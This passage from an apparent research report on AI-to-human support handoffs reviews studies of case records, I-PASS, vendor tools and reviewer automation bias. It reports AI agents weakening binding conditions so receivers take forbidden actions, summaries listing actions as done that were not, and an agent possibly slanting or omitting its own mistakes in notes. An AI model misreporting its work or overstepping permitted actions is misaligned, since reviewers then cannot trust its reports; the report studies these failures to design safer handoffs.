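| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |

Surprisingly, a summary of the whole conversation did worse than its last few messages, partly because the length limit cut off 284 of the 739 summaries. Among the 429 order and conversation tasks with uncut summaries, the structured record still led by 3 points.

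The full history did best in the comparison, but GPT-5.4 still met every requirement in only 58% of tasks when it had to work out the current state from that history. When the researchers gave it the correct current state directly, it met every requirement in 85% of tasks. This suggests that the current state can be hard to work out even from a complete history, which is a good argument for sending both a record of the current state and the full transcript. The record should come first, with the transcript after it for anyone who doubts an entry.

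The advantage of fields over recent messages is less solid than the averages suggest. Li and colleagues also tried requiring a particular field of the receiver's report to match the order's status. The structured record then fell 4 to 10 points behind recent messages in the share of tasks that met every requirement for five of the six receivers, though only one of those gaps was statistically clear. Receivers with the structured record also reported a running total correctly less often, 68% of the time instead of 75%. A shop that limits total refunds on an order should therefore take the total from its ledger, not from a model's notes.

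Even with a good record, the receiver may repeat an action that has already been taken. In 19 tasks, both formats clearly showed that the first agent had already updated the address. Six receivers made a total of 114 attempts at these tasks with each format, and in two of the attempts with the structured record, the receiver updated the address again. A repeated address change would do no harm, but a repeated refund would cost the shop money. The shop should block its refund tool while a cancellation request is open, whatever the record contains.

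In the remaining 300 tasks, the receivers had to find the code relevant to a software fault. The structured record helped all six receivers, most of all when the useful clue came early in the work. On average, it kept 93% of the relevant file locations the first agent had come across, while recent messages kept 13%. A promise made in the first minute of a long chat would drop out of the recent messages in the same way.

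### The cost of finding out again

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work a poor handoff creates for the receiver, also using models on both sides. An agent running the model Qwen3.6-27B began 75 programming tasks, and the researchers interrupted it after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. At each of the 181 interruptions, three successor models continued from the same files. In separate runs, they received no explanation, the full log of the first agent's work, a prose summary, or structured notes.

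The Qwen successor took a median of 99 steps (actions by the model and results from its tools) to finish without an explanation, 41 with the full log, 53 with a summary and 55 with structured notes. Across all three successors, explanations lowered the median number of steps by 20–59% and the total amount of text the model had to process by 42–63%. The savings look smaller when each run is paired with its counterpart. For the Gemma successor with structured notes, the saving is 20% based on the medians but between 1% and 18% based on the paired comparison. The comparison also leaves out the work of writing the notes.

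The successors' gains in speed were more consistent than their gains in accuracy. With the full log, all three solved more tasks, by 6 to 15 percentage points. With summaries or structured notes, only the Devstral successor improved by more than chance could explain.

With only the files to work from, the Qwen successor needed a median of 122 steps when it took over after a failed test, compared with 93 to 101 at the other two points, because the files showed neither what had failed nor why the first agent had changed them. A refund reviewer who sees only the current state of the account lacks the same information, which is another reason to record failed attempts.

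Prose summaries and structured notes performed about equally well here, whereas Li and colleagues found structured fields clearly better. On one task, only the successor with structured notes succeeded, because the notes named both the relevant test and the first agent's doubts about its own partial fix. On another, the structured notes left the test result unclear, and the successor using them failed, while those with the log or the summary succeeded. Fields may still be the better choice for a company because an empty "promises" field is easier to notice than a promise missing from a paragraph, and a program can refuse to hand over a case until the field is filled. Neither benchmark measures this advantage.

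The way the structured notes were filled in is also worth copying. The researchers' code filled some fields straight from the logs, such as the changed files and the last test and its result. The model filled only the fields that required interpretation, such as its understanding of the problem and the recommended next step. In the furniture record, software could likewise fill in the payments, the actions with their times, the open conditions and the deadline, and the agent would describe the uncertainty and make the recommendation. A model that writes the whole record can leave out its own mistakes, which a log would include.

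The full log did best in both studies, but people can't take it in as models do. In *Handoff Debt*, the median opening prompt with the log was 87,000 characters long, which would take a person about an hour to read. Most refund chats are far shorter, so a transcript is a good backup for a reviewer, and for a six-message chat it may be all the reviewer needs.

### What hospitals found out about shift handoffs

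Hospitals have much better evidence on human receivers, because doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied a programme at nine hospitals that taught residents (doctors in specialist training) to follow a fixed order, with the initials I-PASS, in spoken and written handovers. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* lists the elements as illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and synthesis by the receiver.

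Soon's evidence review, *Does a Structured Handover Actually Reduce Errors?*, reports that across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 incidents per 100 admissions, a drop of 30%. Starmer and colleagues found that the spoken part of the handoff took 2.4 minutes per patient before the programme and 2.5 minutes afterwards, a difference well within chance, even though the new handoffs were fuller.

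The hospitals had no comparison group because they introduced the programme everywhere they measured it. Other changes over the same period could therefore have contributed to the result. The programme also included more than the list of headings. Residents had training in communication, senior doctors learned to observe handoffs, and each hospital ran a campaign to keep the practice going. A support team that copies the headings but skips the training shouldn't expect the same 23% improvement.

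Two elements of I-PASS go beyond the furniture record. The first, situational awareness, includes contingency planning, or deciding in advance what to do if a particular thing happens. The agent's recommendation comes close with "if it refuses and the payment completes", but it doesn't cover a customer who never passes the identity check. The second is synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the case while the outgoing doctor is still there to correct misunderstandings. Support software could require the reviewer to pick the open conditions from a list before the refund button works, but reviewers would soon learn to click through it if the answer were always the same.

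Later studies more often show improvements in handoffs than in patients' health. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handoffs before the I-PASS programme and at four points over the following 18 months. Eight of the nine elements they checked had improved notably by the end. Readmissions and several complications showed no statistically significant change. The study therefore doesn't show that patients benefited, though a study of that size could easily miss a real benefit because these outcomes have many causes besides a poor handoff.

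*Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, a resident-led project, identifies the difficulty of getting people to follow the format as the most evident limitation of I-PASS. It cites a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. An AI agent has an advantage here because software can fill in the form every time, but getting the receiver to read it is harder.

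None of these hospital results comes from a support queue, but *Save time and avoid repetition with AI Summaries*, a post by a user on Intercom's community forum, describes the problem in that setting. Before Intercom's product generated summaries, staff who picked up a conversation from the AI agent had to scroll through all of it to see what it had covered. The user writes that staff stopped duplicating steps once they had summaries. The post includes no measurements, so it is useful mainly as a description of how support staff experience rediscovery.

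### What current products send

Most commercial platforms pass on the conversation or a summary of it and leave the rest of the case record to the company. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the most by default. According to its documentation, a transfer can carry the full conversation, the topics the customer raised, the customer's own phrases and every variable the company has defined, plus an optional private message to the receiving worker. If two topics use similar variable names, however, the agent passes on only the most recent value, so a shop that used "status" for both the payment and the identity check would lose one of them.

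A company also has to turn the transfer on. In an agent built directly in Copilot Studio, the standard escalation topic only shows the customer a message, to which the company can add a link to a support site. Under the rubric in *SCOPE*, this doesn't count as a handoff.

By default, Intercom's Fin summarises the conversation and opens a new one for the human worker, with the summary as an internal note. A company using Fin can have its own software add up to 10,000 characters of background above the summary, which is more than enough for the furniture record. However, on the version of Fin for companies that use another help desk, the worker never sees this background. Intercom's documentation gives the example "Customer is requesting a refund and is frustrated", which is about as informative as the bad note in the furniture case.

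Intercom's *AI-Human Collaboration in Support*, a guide for support managers, sets a higher standard by recommending five fields: what the customer asked for, what Fin collected, what Fin found, why it escalated, and the next step. In the guide's example of a useful note, a customer wants a $299 refund on a 34-day-old invoice, the policy allows refunds within 30 days, and the note recommends consulting the account manager before refusing. Intercom tells companies to specify the format rather than let Fin decide what to include, which is sound advice for any AI agent.

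Twilio and Google provide more of a delivery mechanism than a record. According to Twilio's *Escalate to a human agent*, each transfer carries reference numbers for the conversation, the customer's profile and the agent's stored memory, plus any attributes the company adds. The model supplies a reason when it requests the transfer. The reference numbers help only if the receiving system looks them up. Twilio can also show the worker an AI-written summary, but *AI to human handoff* lists this as a beta feature that the company has to enable.

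According to Google Cloud's *CX Agent Studio handoff*, the AI agent ends its part of the conversation with a reason, a message for the customer, a number to transfer the call to and optional extra values. The conversation then continues in Agent Assist, Google's software for human staff. Google Cloud's *Summarization V2 baseline model for chat and voice* describes an earlier version of Google's summary tool, which let companies choose sections such as the customer's situation, the action taken, the resolution and important details like names and numbers.

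Microsoft's default variables, Intercom's five fields and Twilio's package all lack a separate place for promises or binding conditions. A company can add one to any of the three, but only if someone thinks to do so.

Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff* explains that when a caller asks the Salesforce voice agent for a person, the agent by default transfers the call immediately and bypasses its other instructions, so it can't collect information or open a case first. Companies can change a setting so that the agent transfers the call only after the caller has given an email address, or only after the agent has created a case. Creating the case first seems the better rule, because software can do it with information it already has. Requiring an email address could prevent a caller who doesn't have one to hand from reaching a person.

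Intercom lists unread notes among the common failures of handoffs. A direct way to check for this is to see whether staff ask customers for information already in the record. Intercom instead suggests comparing how long staff spend on escalated conversations with how long they spend on those they handle from the start. It takes equal times as a sign that staff may be ignoring the notes. This comparison could easily mislead, because escalated cases are probably harder than average, and equal times might mean the notes are saving a good deal of work.

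## Checking that the summary keeps the conditions that matter

The furniture shop requires an identity check before it pays a refund. Suppose the agent's summary reduces this to "identity check pending". That is accurate, and anyone comparing the summary with the chat would find the check mentioned in both, but it omits the rule that the shop can't pay the refund until the check is complete. A reviewer could easily assume that a colleague is finishing the check and approve the £640.

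### The four parts of a binding condition

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, divide a binding condition into four parts. For the furniture refund, they might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stop status: what nobody may do yet | Do not refund. |
| Prerequisite: what would lift the stop | The customer passes an identity check that uses contact details already on the account. |
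| Owner: who can settle it | The account security team. |
| Fallback: what staff may do meanwhile | Tell the customer that the shop is still looking into the second payment. |

"Identity check pending" includes only part of the prerequisite. Even the fuller record in the previous section had just "Identity check: open" under the heading "Binding conditions". The heading implies that the case must wait until the check is finished, but the entry omits who can finish it.

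Sun and colleagues tested whether language models preserve such conditions when they pass work on. They wrote office tasks, such as exporting customer data or sharing a document outside the company, in which policy forbade an action until somebody settled a condition. One model read the full policy and correctly identified the condition. The next step produced a handoff, and a receiving model chose an action based on the handoff and the goal, without seeing the full policy. The permissions stayed the same throughout, so a condition could weaken only through the handoff.

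In one task, a document for a vendor still lacked security approval. The handoff described the approval as a formality to complete afterwards. The receiving model acknowledged that approval was missing but asked to send the document anyway.

The main experiment had 1,296 runs on six model configurations. These are some of the results:

| How the handoff treated the condition | Conditions weakened | Forbidden actions |
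|---|---|---|
| Carried it forward unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it but kept fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for the receiver to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |

"Weakened" covers conditions that lost some of their parts as well as those that became caveats, so the 97.2% includes more than subtle rewording. The figure comes from only 72 runs, in which a model simulated the rounds of compression within a single response. In a separate comparison with 48 runs per method, one light summary weakened 25% of conditions and led to no forbidden actions, while an ordinary two-step handoff weakened all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54% of runs. A support product that summarises each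 case once is probably closer to the 25%. If a case passes from the agent to a front-line worker and then to a specialist, with a new summary each time, the summaries could weaken more conditions.

The share of weakened conditions also depends on the model. It ranged from 16% to 70% across the six configurations in the main experiment, so a company needs to measure the share for its own configuration.

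### Restoring the missing parts

Sun and colleagues then ran each of 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, through two versions of the receiving step. Without repairs, the receiving model recognised the condition as binding in 6.2% of runs and chose the forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four parts restored, it recognised the condition as binding in 99.2% of runs and never chose the forbidden action.

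The stop status mattered most. When the researchers restored everything except the stop status, recognition reached only 40.6%, and 7% of runs still ended in a forbidden action. When they left out any one of the other parts instead, recognition stayed above 90%, with no forbidden actions. In a related experiment, adding the prerequisite alone reduced forbidden actions only from 81.2% to 73.4%, while adding the stop status alone eliminated them. A support team that can fit only one line about the identity check on the screen should therefore write "Do not refund yet". The other three parts still matter, because a reviewer who knows only that they can't issue the refund yet has no way to move the case along.

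Besides changing the wording, the repairs updated the handoff's status fields and, when they added a fallback, replaced the recommended action. But the new recommendation can't explain the whole effect, because forbidden actions also fell to zero when the researchers left out the fallback.

Every receiver in these experiments was a model instructed to trust the handoff and not let a caveat stop it, so the 85.2% doesn't show how often people would pay a forbidden refund. An experienced worker knows the shop's rule and may read "pending" as "stop", though a new recruit may not. The rates of weakening are more relevant to support work, because a model writes the handoff there too.

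### How a correct decision can hide a damaged record

Sun and colleagues also kept the 64 handoffs unchanged but told the receiving model to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still defective. Anyone checking only the final actions would have thought the handoffs were fine.

The same can happen at the furniture shop if its software disables the refund button while the identity check is open. The block prevents a wrong payment, but the note still contains "identity check pending" when the case moves to the evening shift, or to a manager who can override the block. A low number of wrong refunds doesn't prove the summaries are good, so someone has to inspect them.

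### What physicians found in AI-written notes

In an early test of AI summaries on real hospital cases, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2, now a very old model, to write the notes that go with patients from the emergency department to a ward (*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*). Three emergency physicians, all among the paper's authors, rated a model's note and a physician's note for each of 50 patients. The model's notes averaged 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness, against 4.36 for the physicians' notes, and 4.06 for safety, against 4.50. The rate of incorrectness was 9.6% for the model and 2.0% for the physicians.

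Invented facts were rare and posed little risk, but omissions and faulty reasoning were more dangerous. The physicians gave the model's omissions the second-worst safety score, one step short of life-threatening, in 8.7% of ratings, and gave its reasoning that score in 7.3%. No physician-written note received a score that low for either problem.

Omissions were also prominent in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026). Ten physicians left 147 comments on summaries from a tool already in use, and most of the feedback was positive. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. However, one summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate".

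The closest parallel to a refund case is in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4o summarised 31 phone calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. Resident physicians rated the summaries 4.6 out of 5 on average, although pairs of raters agreed only slightly better than chance. Several times, a summary listed a drug as given when the doctor on the phone had only considered it or had it ready. Wrenn and colleagues point out that a receiving doctor can look at the vital signs and disagree with the summary's reading of them, but has no such evidence about whether the patient got a drug. In the same way, a summary could list a refund as completed when the agent had prepared it but never sent it.

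The instructions to the model may have caused some of the errors. They asked for the number of minutes since the chest pain began, and seven of the 31 summaries contained inferred times that nobody had stated on the call. If a case can't be handed over until every field has an entry, a model may likewise invent one, so "not stated" has to count as a valid entry.

A summary can also present a tentative plan as final. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) found this among the errors in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summaries of 100 emergency visits. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), an AI summary correctly reported a higher dose of a diabetes drug but attributed it to worsening control of the disease, when the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the drug.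 In a refund case, a mistake like that could lead the reviewer to check the wrong thing.

Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing because a reviewer who reads only the summary would have trouble noticing any of them.

### Slanted wording

A summary can also be accurate and complete but slanted. "Customer is demanding money again" and "Customer asks for the second payment back" could describe the same message.

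In *Do Words Matter?* (2018), Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues gave 413 medical students and residents one of two chart notes about the same fictional man with sickle cell disease, one neutral and the other stigmatising. According to the published correction, readers of the stigmatising note scored 20.3 for their attitude to the patient, against 25.1 for readers of the neutral note, on a scale from 7 to 35. Residents who read the stigmatising note also chose less intensive pain treatment, scoring 4.7 against 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7.

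Slanted wording may also affect what people remember. For *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes* (2024), Wesevich, Langan and colleagues recorded a slanted and a neutral version of real spoken handoffs about Black patients. In one neutral version, a diabetic woman halved her dose after symptoms of low blood sugar. In the slanted version, she did so because she "thought" her sugar was low but "never actually checked". The 169 trainees each heard up to three handoffs and answered a question about the clinical facts after each. When the slanted version blamed the patient or her family, 77% answered correctly, against 93% for the neutral version. Across all the kinds of slant tested, the difference was smaller, 88% against 92%, and could be chance. The slanted versions were also chattier and 16 seconds longer on average, so blame may not fully explain the lower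 scores.

The order of the facts and the choice of terms can matter even when nobody is blamed. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, Monick and Zhang (2025) gave 39 emergency physicians a case that suggested a blood clot in the lung. One version opened with the telltale signs in textbook terms, while the other scattered the same facts through the text in plainer words. Physicians who read the first version were more likely to list a clot among their three diagnoses. Among the 32 who listed it, those who had read the first version were much more likely to put it first.

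The emphasis there pointed towards the intended diagnosis, but emphasis can also lead doctors away from one, as a study of 108,000 heart-failure patients described by UCLA Health suggests. All the patients had come to an emergency department short of breath. When the visit reason on file mentioned their heart failure, doctors were about a third less likely to test for a clot, although clots were equally common in both groups. The study was observational, but its sample is far larger than in any of the experiments.

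One experiment found no effect from a misleading handover, but it could hardly have detected a delay in diagnosis. In *The impact of the framing effect on performance* (Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan, 2025), 34 doctors took over a simulated patient with a blocked breathing tube. Half received the misleading handover, which described the patient as a poorly controlled asthmatic. The median time to diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups, but the simulation ended 240 seconds after the patient's oxygen began to fall, so at least half of each group seem to have run out of time.

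Slanted wording clearly affects attitudes and probably affects some decisions, but there is less evidence about its effect on memory. None of these experiments involved support staff. At Taobao, workers made less effort after emotional escalations, and a label like "frustrated" might contribute to that, though Wang and colleagues didn't test it. Quoting the customer instead would avoid the problem without leaving out anything needed to decide on a refund, since frustration doesn't affect whether someone is entitled to one.

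People sometimes slant a handoff on purpose. In *Dropping the baton* (2025), emergency physicians describe framing a patient's condition "nicely" to justify a request to another department. An agent that recommends a refund and also writes the summary might likewise select facts that support the refund, so it would be wise to fill in the facts before the agent makes its recommendation.

### A procedure for checking summaries

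The most reliable protection is to have software copy the binding conditions from the *system of record*, the database the company treats as authoritative, such as its payment ledger or identity service. Hartman and colleagues did this when they used ordinary code to copy laboratory results, vital signs and medications into the notes. For refunds, the shop can write the four parts of the identity condition once and have software fetch the current status whenever a reviewer opens the case.

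Some conditions exist only in the conversation. If a customer writes "don't send it to that card, it was stolen", the restriction isn't in any database, so the model has to pick it up from the chat.

Each sentence the model writes should link to its source. "Customer disputes the second payment" would link to the customer's message, and "refund issued" to a transaction number. Software can then reject "refund issued" if the transaction doesn't exist. Wrenn and colleagues suggest including quotations from the transcript so that physicians can confirm critical information. Quoting customers' instructions would work equally well. Links and quotations help a reviewer check what is in the summary, but they can't show what the model left out.

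To find omissions, someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the transcripts and logs. The checker should read the transcript first and list every condition, promise and completed action before opening the summary, because someone who starts with the summary will tend to confirm what it contains. For each condition, the checker can check whether the summary keeps all four parts and whether it presents anything tentative as settled.

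Yes-or-no questions like these are probably easier to answer consistently than a rating out of five, but they still need clear definitions. In a study by Sun and colleagues, the results of an automatic checker matched those of a panel of five model judges 93% of the time on whether a condition still restricted action, but only 65% of the time on whether the handoff preserved the condition's owner. Two people should therefore check some of the same cases and discuss any differences. Automatic scores based on similar wording are a poor substitute for these checks. In the study by Hartman and colleagues, such scores ranked the model's notes above the physicians' notes, but the physicians who read both ranked the model's notes lower.

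The sample should come from cases that had binding conditions, including those that ended well. If a checker finds no faults in *n* randomly chosen summaries, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). That limit is about 3% for 100 clean summaries and 1% for 300. The shop should repeat the check whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

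### Having the receiver restate the case

Even a perfect summary fails if the reviewer misreads it. Zhu and colleagues propose a pattern called "distributed expertise with tested handover" for handing responsibility from one person or team to another. Before anyone relies on the handover, the receiving team explains the scope of what it is taking on, applies the relevant knowledge, finds the right experts and identifies open questions. If this check reveals gaps, they are clarified and the team is checked again. Authorising the transfer is a separate decision.

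A refund reviewer could do a much smaller version by writing one sentence on what must happen before the money goes out and who can make it happen. A question that makes the reviewer apply the condition would be a better test than one they can answer by copying. For instance, the question on the screen could be whether the shop may send the identity code to the new phone number the customer has offered. A reviewer who answers yes has misunderstood the condition, even if they can repeat it word for word.

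A reviewer who reads "identity check pending" can restate it faithfully and still be wrong, because the error is in the summary. In an I-PASS handoff, the outgoing doctor could correct the misunderstanding, but an AI agent that wrote the faulty summary might confirm it. The shop should therefore compare the reviewer's answer with the system of record, not the summary.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a successful read-back doesn't prove full understanding, that the checks take time, and that records of individual competence can become intrusive. They haven't tested the pattern on anyone, and their only example is a hypothetical team taking over responsibility for an energy-storage material. They say the pattern needs evaluation with a real receiving team. The transfers they had in mind are also very different from a five-minute refund. The shop could start by asking for a restatement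 on a random half of refunds above its £200 limit and checking whether reviewers miss fewer open conditions in that half.

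## How often reviewers accept a wrong recommendation

A reviewer with a complete and accurate case record can still approve a refund the shop doesn't owe, because the agent recommended it. Counting these bad approvals doesn't show how often the recommendation caused them. If reviewers approve 45% of the refunds the agent mistakenly recommends, they would have approved some of those without the recommendation.

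### Comparing wrong advice with no advice

Researchers measure automation bias by comparing the errors people make with wrong advice to the errors they make on the same cases with no advice. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulator study, students without a message panel missed only 3% of the events, so the researchers could attribute most of the misses by students with a panel to the panel itself.

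The furniture shop could make the same comparison using closed refund cases whose correct outcome it knows. In a hypothetical result, reviewers get 20% of the cases wrong on their own, 45% wrong when the screen shows a wrong recommendation, and 8% wrong when it shows a right one. Wrong recommendations then account for 25 of the 45 percentage points, and the difficulty of the cases accounts for the other 20.

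Showing the recommendation therefore helps only if the agent is right often enough. If the agent is right in a share *q* of cases, reviewers who see its advice have an error rate of

8% × *q* + 45% × (1 − *q*)

This is below 20% when *q* is greater than (45 − 20) / (45 − 8), or about 68%. An agent that is right two times out of three would make these reviewers slightly worse.

The same figures imply that review reduces errors only when the agent is right less than about 87% of the time. Reviewers correct 55% of the wrong recommendations but turn 8% of the right ones into wrong decisions, so above that accuracy they introduce more errors than they correct.

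| Agent's accuracy | Errors: reviewer alone | Errors: reviewer with advice | Errors: agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 22.8% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 15.4% | 20% |
| 95% | 20% | 9.9% | 5% |

In the last row, out of 1,000 recommendations, reviewers would correct about 28 of the 50 wrong ones and wrongly change 76 of the 950 right ones, adding more errors than they remove. Review may still be worthwhile if the 28 corrections stop payments to thieves and the 76 new errors are refusals that customers can appeal. But a company that reviews cases only to reduce the number of errors should check which row matches its own reviews.

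### Escalated cases are harder than average

This calculation should use the agent's accuracy on the cases it hands over, not its overall accuracy, because reviewers don't see an average sample of its work. Suppose the agent is right in 95% of all cases but hands over the 10% it finds hardest, and is right in only 60% of those. It is then right in almost 99% of the cases it keeps. The 60% row of the table applies to the reviewers, so the advice makes their decisions worse, even though the shop's managers see 95% and conclude that it must help.

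Reviewers working alone also make more errors on hard cases, which moves the break-even point. If their error rates on such cases were 35% alone, 60% with wrong advice and 15% with right advice, the agent would need to be right only about 56% of the time to break even, and its recommendations would help a little. The shop therefore has to measure both the reviewers' error rates and the agent's accuracy on escalated cases.

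The £640 refund goes to a person because of its size, and it may be no harder to decide than a £50 one. A case the agent hands over because of low confidence or repeated failure is probably harder. The case record includes the reason for escalation, so the shop can calculate the agent's accuracy for each reason. It may find that it should show the agent's recommendation for large refunds and hide it for cases where the agent was unsure.

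In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how well people and a model do on cases where the model's answer is uncertain. They paid online participants to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and let them search the web. GPT-4o, without web access, rated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these ratings so that, for example, about 70% of statements rated at 70% were true.

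Someone who always followed GPT-4o would have been right about 73.3% of all statements. Following it on statements it rated at 50% is no better than tossing a coin, but participants who saw that rating were right 62% of the time. People who saw no ratings were right about 68.9% of all statements and about 64% of those in the model's uncertain range. The model's accuracy therefore fell much more than people's did on the cases where it was uncertain.

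The researchers also tested a form of escalation in which GPT-4o decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. Overall accuracy was 74.9% when people saw the model's rating and 74.7% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were useful on the uncertain cases, but showing them the model's rating made almost no difference.

A newer model would be uncertain less often, but the cases it was still uncertain about are the ones that would go to people. Support staff may also get less warning than these participants, who were shown an accurate 55% chance that the model was right. An agent might write "Refund £640" just as firmly when its chance of being right is 55% as when it is 95%.

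### What wrong advice does to professionals

Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

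Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages understate the effect of an error, because both groups had sound advice on three of the cases. If they did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases where the advice contained an error. Some of them may not have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

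The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show how much of the gap is harm from wrong advice. If these physicians would have diagnosed 85% of the altered cases correctly on their own, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 23 points. If they would have managed only 70%, it lowered their accuracy by 8 points, and the rest of the gap is the benefit of good advice to the other group. The problem also occurs with newer models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians given flawed advice from ChatGPT-5.1 did better when the screen also rated the advice's reliability, so physicians without the rating missed errors they could have caught.

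*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. The 27 radiologists categorized mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong, but still rated only 45.5% correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

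This experiment also compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. A study of 223 health professionals appears to have measured accuracy without advice as well. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline. Right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds, since a probability can grow tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less). Wrong advice can therefore make professionals less accurate, although the size of this effect in the other two experiments remains uncertain.

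All three experiments showed people a wrong recommendation, so they measure only errors of commission, not how often professionals make errors of omission, such as overlooking the unfinished identity check.

### Which errors reviewers catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tested the task closest to back-office review. In the experiment, 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors. Each worker saw ten figures, each with the table it came from and the rules for a valid answer on the same screen. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

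Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits. They caught about 77% of the errors in which the AI took a real figure from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of those in which the figure was in the table but broke one of the rules.

Lack of knowledge also led workers to reject a correct figure. To recognise that one company's figure was right, they had to know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers handled that table correctly, so most of them rejected the figure. The low catch rate for broken rules may therefore reflect confusion as much as deference, and the two can't be separated without a group that worked unaided.

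A refund team is likely to see a similar pattern. Reviewers will probably notice if the agent writes £460 instead of £640, because they can check the amount against the log next to it. They are more likely to miss the error if the agent counts the 30-day return period from the order date when the policy counts it from delivery. A single catch rate for the whole queue would hide this difference, and modern language models probably misread policies more often than they miscopy figures.

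Beck and colleagues also tested what happens when it takes more work to disagree than to agree. Half the workers could reject a figure with one click, while the other half also had to type in the correct value. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures. They let more wrong ones through, but they also spoiled fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%. (In a regression that allowed for the workers' backgrounds, the difference in accuracy disappeared.)

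The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to disagree without making them less accurate overall. But a review is meant to catch errors, and reviewers will probably catch fewer if the form requires a written reason only when they reject a recommendation. The shop might not notice, because it could mistake fewer rejections for an improvement in the agent.

### Deference to an AI and deference to a colleague

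People also go along with colleagues, so some of this deference may have nothing to do with AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) compared deference to AI with deference to colleagues among 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, already marked 5 out of 10, and gave it their own mark. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had.

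The 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were right, so the exercise deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so it deserved a 2. A list showed which answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one.

| Version | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark |
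|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

In the harsh version, the AI label made the remaining error 14% larger in the raw figures and 22% larger after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. In the lenient version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The label's effect was small compared with the error that remained under either label. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be 3 points off. Even when the 5 was labelled as a colleague's, the average teacher was still 1.38 points from the fair mark in the harsh version and 1.93 in the lenient one, on a task that needed only counting. Some teachers may have had their own reasons to depart from a simple count, but Goulas and colleagues also report that the marks clustered around the suggested one. Replacing the AI's recommendation with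 a junior colleague's would probably remove only a small part of the error.

Their explanation for the effect of the label is less convincing. They attribute most of it to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent than a harsh colleague, but also report that teachers rated the human marker as more able in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have done so partly to justify their choice.

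If the result carries over to refunds, where a wrongful refusal corresponds to the harsh mark, reviewers might let an agent's refusal stand when they would have questioned a colleague's. A shop could overlook such errors for a long time because a wrongful refusal looks like money saved, unlike a wrongful refund, which appears in the accounts as a loss.

### People who follow the AI too little

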